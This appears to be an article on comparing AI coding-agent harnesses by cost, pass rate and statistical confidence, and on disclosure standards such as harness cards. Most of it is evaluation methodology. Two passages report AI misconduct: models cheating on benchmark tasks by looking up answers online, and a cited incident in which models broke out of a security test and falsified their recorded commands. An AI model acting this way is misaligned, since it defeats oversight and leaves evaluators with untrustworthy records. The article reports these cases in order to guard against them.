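*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compares Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 coding tasks. It measures cost by the time spent on rented graphics chips, which avoids the problem of counting tokens. Each combination of model and harness solved between 28 and 33 tasks. Changing the harness about doubled the cost with GLM-5.3-Flash, from $0.69 per solved task in Codex to $1.41 in each of the other two, but made little difference with Qwen3.8-27B, which cost between $0.29 and $0.36 per solved task in all three.

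Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, from November 2026, is the largest comparison so far. It reports 27,280 runs, in which five models attempted 62 tasks four times in each of 22 harness configurations. Runta sells the environments in which the agents ran, and its partner Baseten served all five models, so both companies gain if more people run such tests.

Depending on the model, switching from the cheapest harness to the most expensive one multiplied the cost per task by between 1.8 and 5.0. The best-value harness was different for each model. Codex was the cheapest per task with GLM-5.3 but ranked 16th with Kimi K3. Runta checked the winners by randomly resampling the 62 tasks 4,000 times. Codex stayed first with GLM-5.3 in 99.6% of the samples, but the other four winners came first in only 25% to 53%. The results are good evidence that the cheapest harness depends on the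 model, but for most models they don't settle which harness to buy.

The models, whose list prices differ by 20 times or more, accounted for 92.8% of the variation in cost, measured on a logarithmic scale. The harness's general effect accounted for 2.3%. The remaining 4.9% came from noise and from how particular models and harnesses worked together.

Runta picks its winners mainly by cost per solved task, which can mislead a buyer whose failures are expensive. Averaged over the five models, the harnesses cost between about $0.56 and $0.90 per task and passed between 50.6% and 61.9% of tasks. If a failure costs $40, the 11.3-point difference in pass rate is worth about $4.50 per task, far more than the difference of about $0.34 in running cost.

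### Running the candidates

Every candidate should attempt the same tasks with the same limits and permissions, each time in a fresh container. The evaluator should also keep each harness on the same version throughout the test. During imec's test, an update to Claude Code broke its caching, and the share of input that the server could reuse fell from 97% to 30%. Mixing the order of the runs, instead of finishing one model before starting the next, keeps a temporary slowdown at the provider from affecting only one model.

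Costs should come from actual bills, since a low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap run. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but made the most calls and averaged 144 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. Failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. Strong models with similar pass rates can also differ in cost. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code solved 34.4% and 33.8% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, but Sol was about 40% cheaper, according to Terminal-Bench.

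Repeating some of the runs shows how much the results vary by chance. Running a quarter of the tasks three times each is usually enough to see whether a model succeeds reliably.

Someone then has to read the logs, starting with the tasks where the candidates' results differ. Audits of Runta's logs flagged 216 runs for cheating, including 163 in which the model had looked up answers online, and Runta scored all the flagged runs as zero. NIST recommends setting clear rules in the task prompt. Without them, one model may search the web and another may not, only because they interpret the task differently.

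Expensive faults also show up in the logs. In imec's test, one or two agents in Pi kept getting stuck, repeating the same text until the system stopped them after four hours. Assuming a fix was coming, imec left these runs out of Pi's figures. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the harness's potential, but a customer would have paid for those runs.

### Reporting groups instead of ranks

Suppose the organization tests A and B on 100 jobs. A solves 60, including 15 that B fails, and B solves 50, including five that A fails. A's 10-point lead is statistically significant by McNemar's test, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

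The organization can be fairly sure that A solves more jobs, but not that A is worth the money. At $40 per failure, a lead of 1.5 points is worth $0.60 per task, and a lead of 18.5 points is worth $7.40. A costs $2 more per task, so the test results are consistent with anything from a loss of $1.40 to a saving of $5.40 per task.

A is still the better bet, with an expected saving of $2 per task. Whether to pay for a larger test depends on the volume of work. At 100 tasks a month, the expected saving is $200 a month, and more testing would probably cost more than it saved. At 10,000 tasks a month, the saving is $20,000, which could justify a larger test.

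A model C that solved 58 jobs at $1.50 an attempt would cost $18.30 per task. With so few jobs, the differences of two successes and $0.70 per task are too small to separate C from A. The report should group A and C together rather than rank C first, give the intervals, and leave the choice between them to other considerations, such as speed or what the staff already know.

Two models may also work better together. If B tries every task first and A attempts only B's 50 failures, they solve 65. The average cost is $1 + 0.50 × $3 + 0.35 × $40, or $16.50 per task, compared with $19 for A alone. That $2.50 saving has to cover the cost of detecting B's failures, and A's runs on those harder tasks may cost more than $3. Zellinger and Thomson found that a single large model often beat such a sequence, depending on how well the system detected the small model's errors. The approach suits coding tasks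 with good tests better than open-ended work.

### What to cut when money is short

Testing four models in two harnesses, with three runs of each of 100 tasks, takes 2,400 runs, which would cost $4,800 at $2 per run. *SecProbe* estimates a cost of about $5,000, including a contingency, for running 353 tasks once with nine models in two harnesses, or roughly $0.80 per run.

An organization can best save money by first dropping candidates that are far behind in public rankings, which are fairly good at identifying weak models. It can then drop any harness it wouldn't use. After that, it can cut repeat runs, because attempting 100 tasks once gives a better estimate of performance on new work than attempting 33 tasks three times. Testing two models in one harness, with three runs on a quarter of the tasks and one run on the rest, reduces the example to 300 runs and $600.

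If tasks are scarce because each takes an engineer a day to prepare, it makes more sense to keep the repeats. The number of tasks should be the last thing to cut, since even a comparison with 100 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

Setting a low spending limit per task is a bad way to save money. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write and update software tests, gave each agent about $3 per task, then recalculated the scores with every task that cost more than $1 counted as a failure. On writing new tests, Claude Code fell from 70.6% to 44.2%, and SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.5% to 18.8%. The two agents that used Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less. An agent that knew about the lower limit might have spent less, but a tight limit can still favor some systems over others. Reading the logs is also worth the effort, since one undetected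 fault can waste the whole test.

### The harness card and other disclosures

An organization that relies on someone else's comparison needs to know how it was done. Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "harness card" covering seven parts of the harness:

| Part | What the card records |
|---|---|
| Execution | where the code runs, network access, limits on steps and time |
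| Tools | the tools available and how errors are reported |
| Context | the maximum size, and how the harness shortens or retrieves history |
| Scheduling | the agent loop, retries and stopping rule |
| Observability | which logs and checkpoints are kept |
| Verification | checks on the model's output, including tests |
| Governance | permissions and points where a person must approve |

The card for their full harness, for example, lists a 50-step limit, a 32,000-token context and three attempts after a tool failure. They also want evaluators to test at least two models in two harnesses, so readers can see whether the gap between the models changes with the harness.

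Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that a card written at release can go out of date because some agents can edit their own tools and settings during a run. They propose recording what shipped, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of each run, any important changes during it, and the state at the end. For an ordinary comparison with a fixed harness, the records from release and from the start of each run are probably enough.

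Current practice falls well short of either proposal. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and failures. The eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact container used. The audit is small, and only one person did the scoring. It also covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later leaderboard entries, which may disclose more or less.

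For a buyer, a published result should include at least:

- the exact model version, provider, reasoning effort and date
- the harness version and any settings that differ from the defaults
- the list of tasks, the version of the grader and an identifier for the exact container
- limits on steps, tokens and time, and whether the agent could use the web
- the outcome of every run on every task, including excluded runs and the reason for excluding them
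- the tokens, time and money spent on each task.

The outcome of each task may be the most useful thing to report about a run, because it makes paired tests possible and lets a buyer recalculate the scores on the tasks closest to its own work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for reporting a run has fields for the overall score and the number of failures of each kind, but not for the outcome of each task.

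### The burden of disclosure and reasons for secrecy

Most of this information already exists in configuration files and logs, so software can collect it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source harnesses to save a record at the end of every run. They estimate that each further record takes almost no extra work. That seems right for version numbers and limits, but a person has to describe how a harness chooses what to put in the context and classify failures. Requiring every field could also discourage small research groups from publishing, so a short mandatory list is better than a long one that people ignore.

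Developers have a stronger reason to object when the harness is the product, because a competitor could copy a good method for shortening the history or recovering from errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have strong incentives to make their harnesses different. A company might also worry that publishing its permission rules would help attackers.

These are good reasons to keep source code and prompts private, but not to withhold the version number, the limits, the cost or the outcome on each task. Gertler and colleagues suggest a compromise for the private parts. The developer publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file, and keeps the file so that an authorized auditor can check it. Outsiders can then see that two results used the same prompt without reading it.

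A record can also be wrong if the agent can interfere with it. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test. The investigators found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some false entries, all small in scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend storing the record where the agent can't write to it and checking it against independent observations.

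Gertler and colleagues found no law that requires a common harness record, although the EU's AI Act and several other laws require related documentation for some systems. They expect pressure to come from leaderboards that reject incomplete entries and from large buyers that require disclosure in their contracts. They cite as a precedent the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became a formal process under a US executive order. A buyer too small to set such terms can still ask the vendor for the outcomes on each task and, if the vendor refuses, give little weight to a narrow lead.
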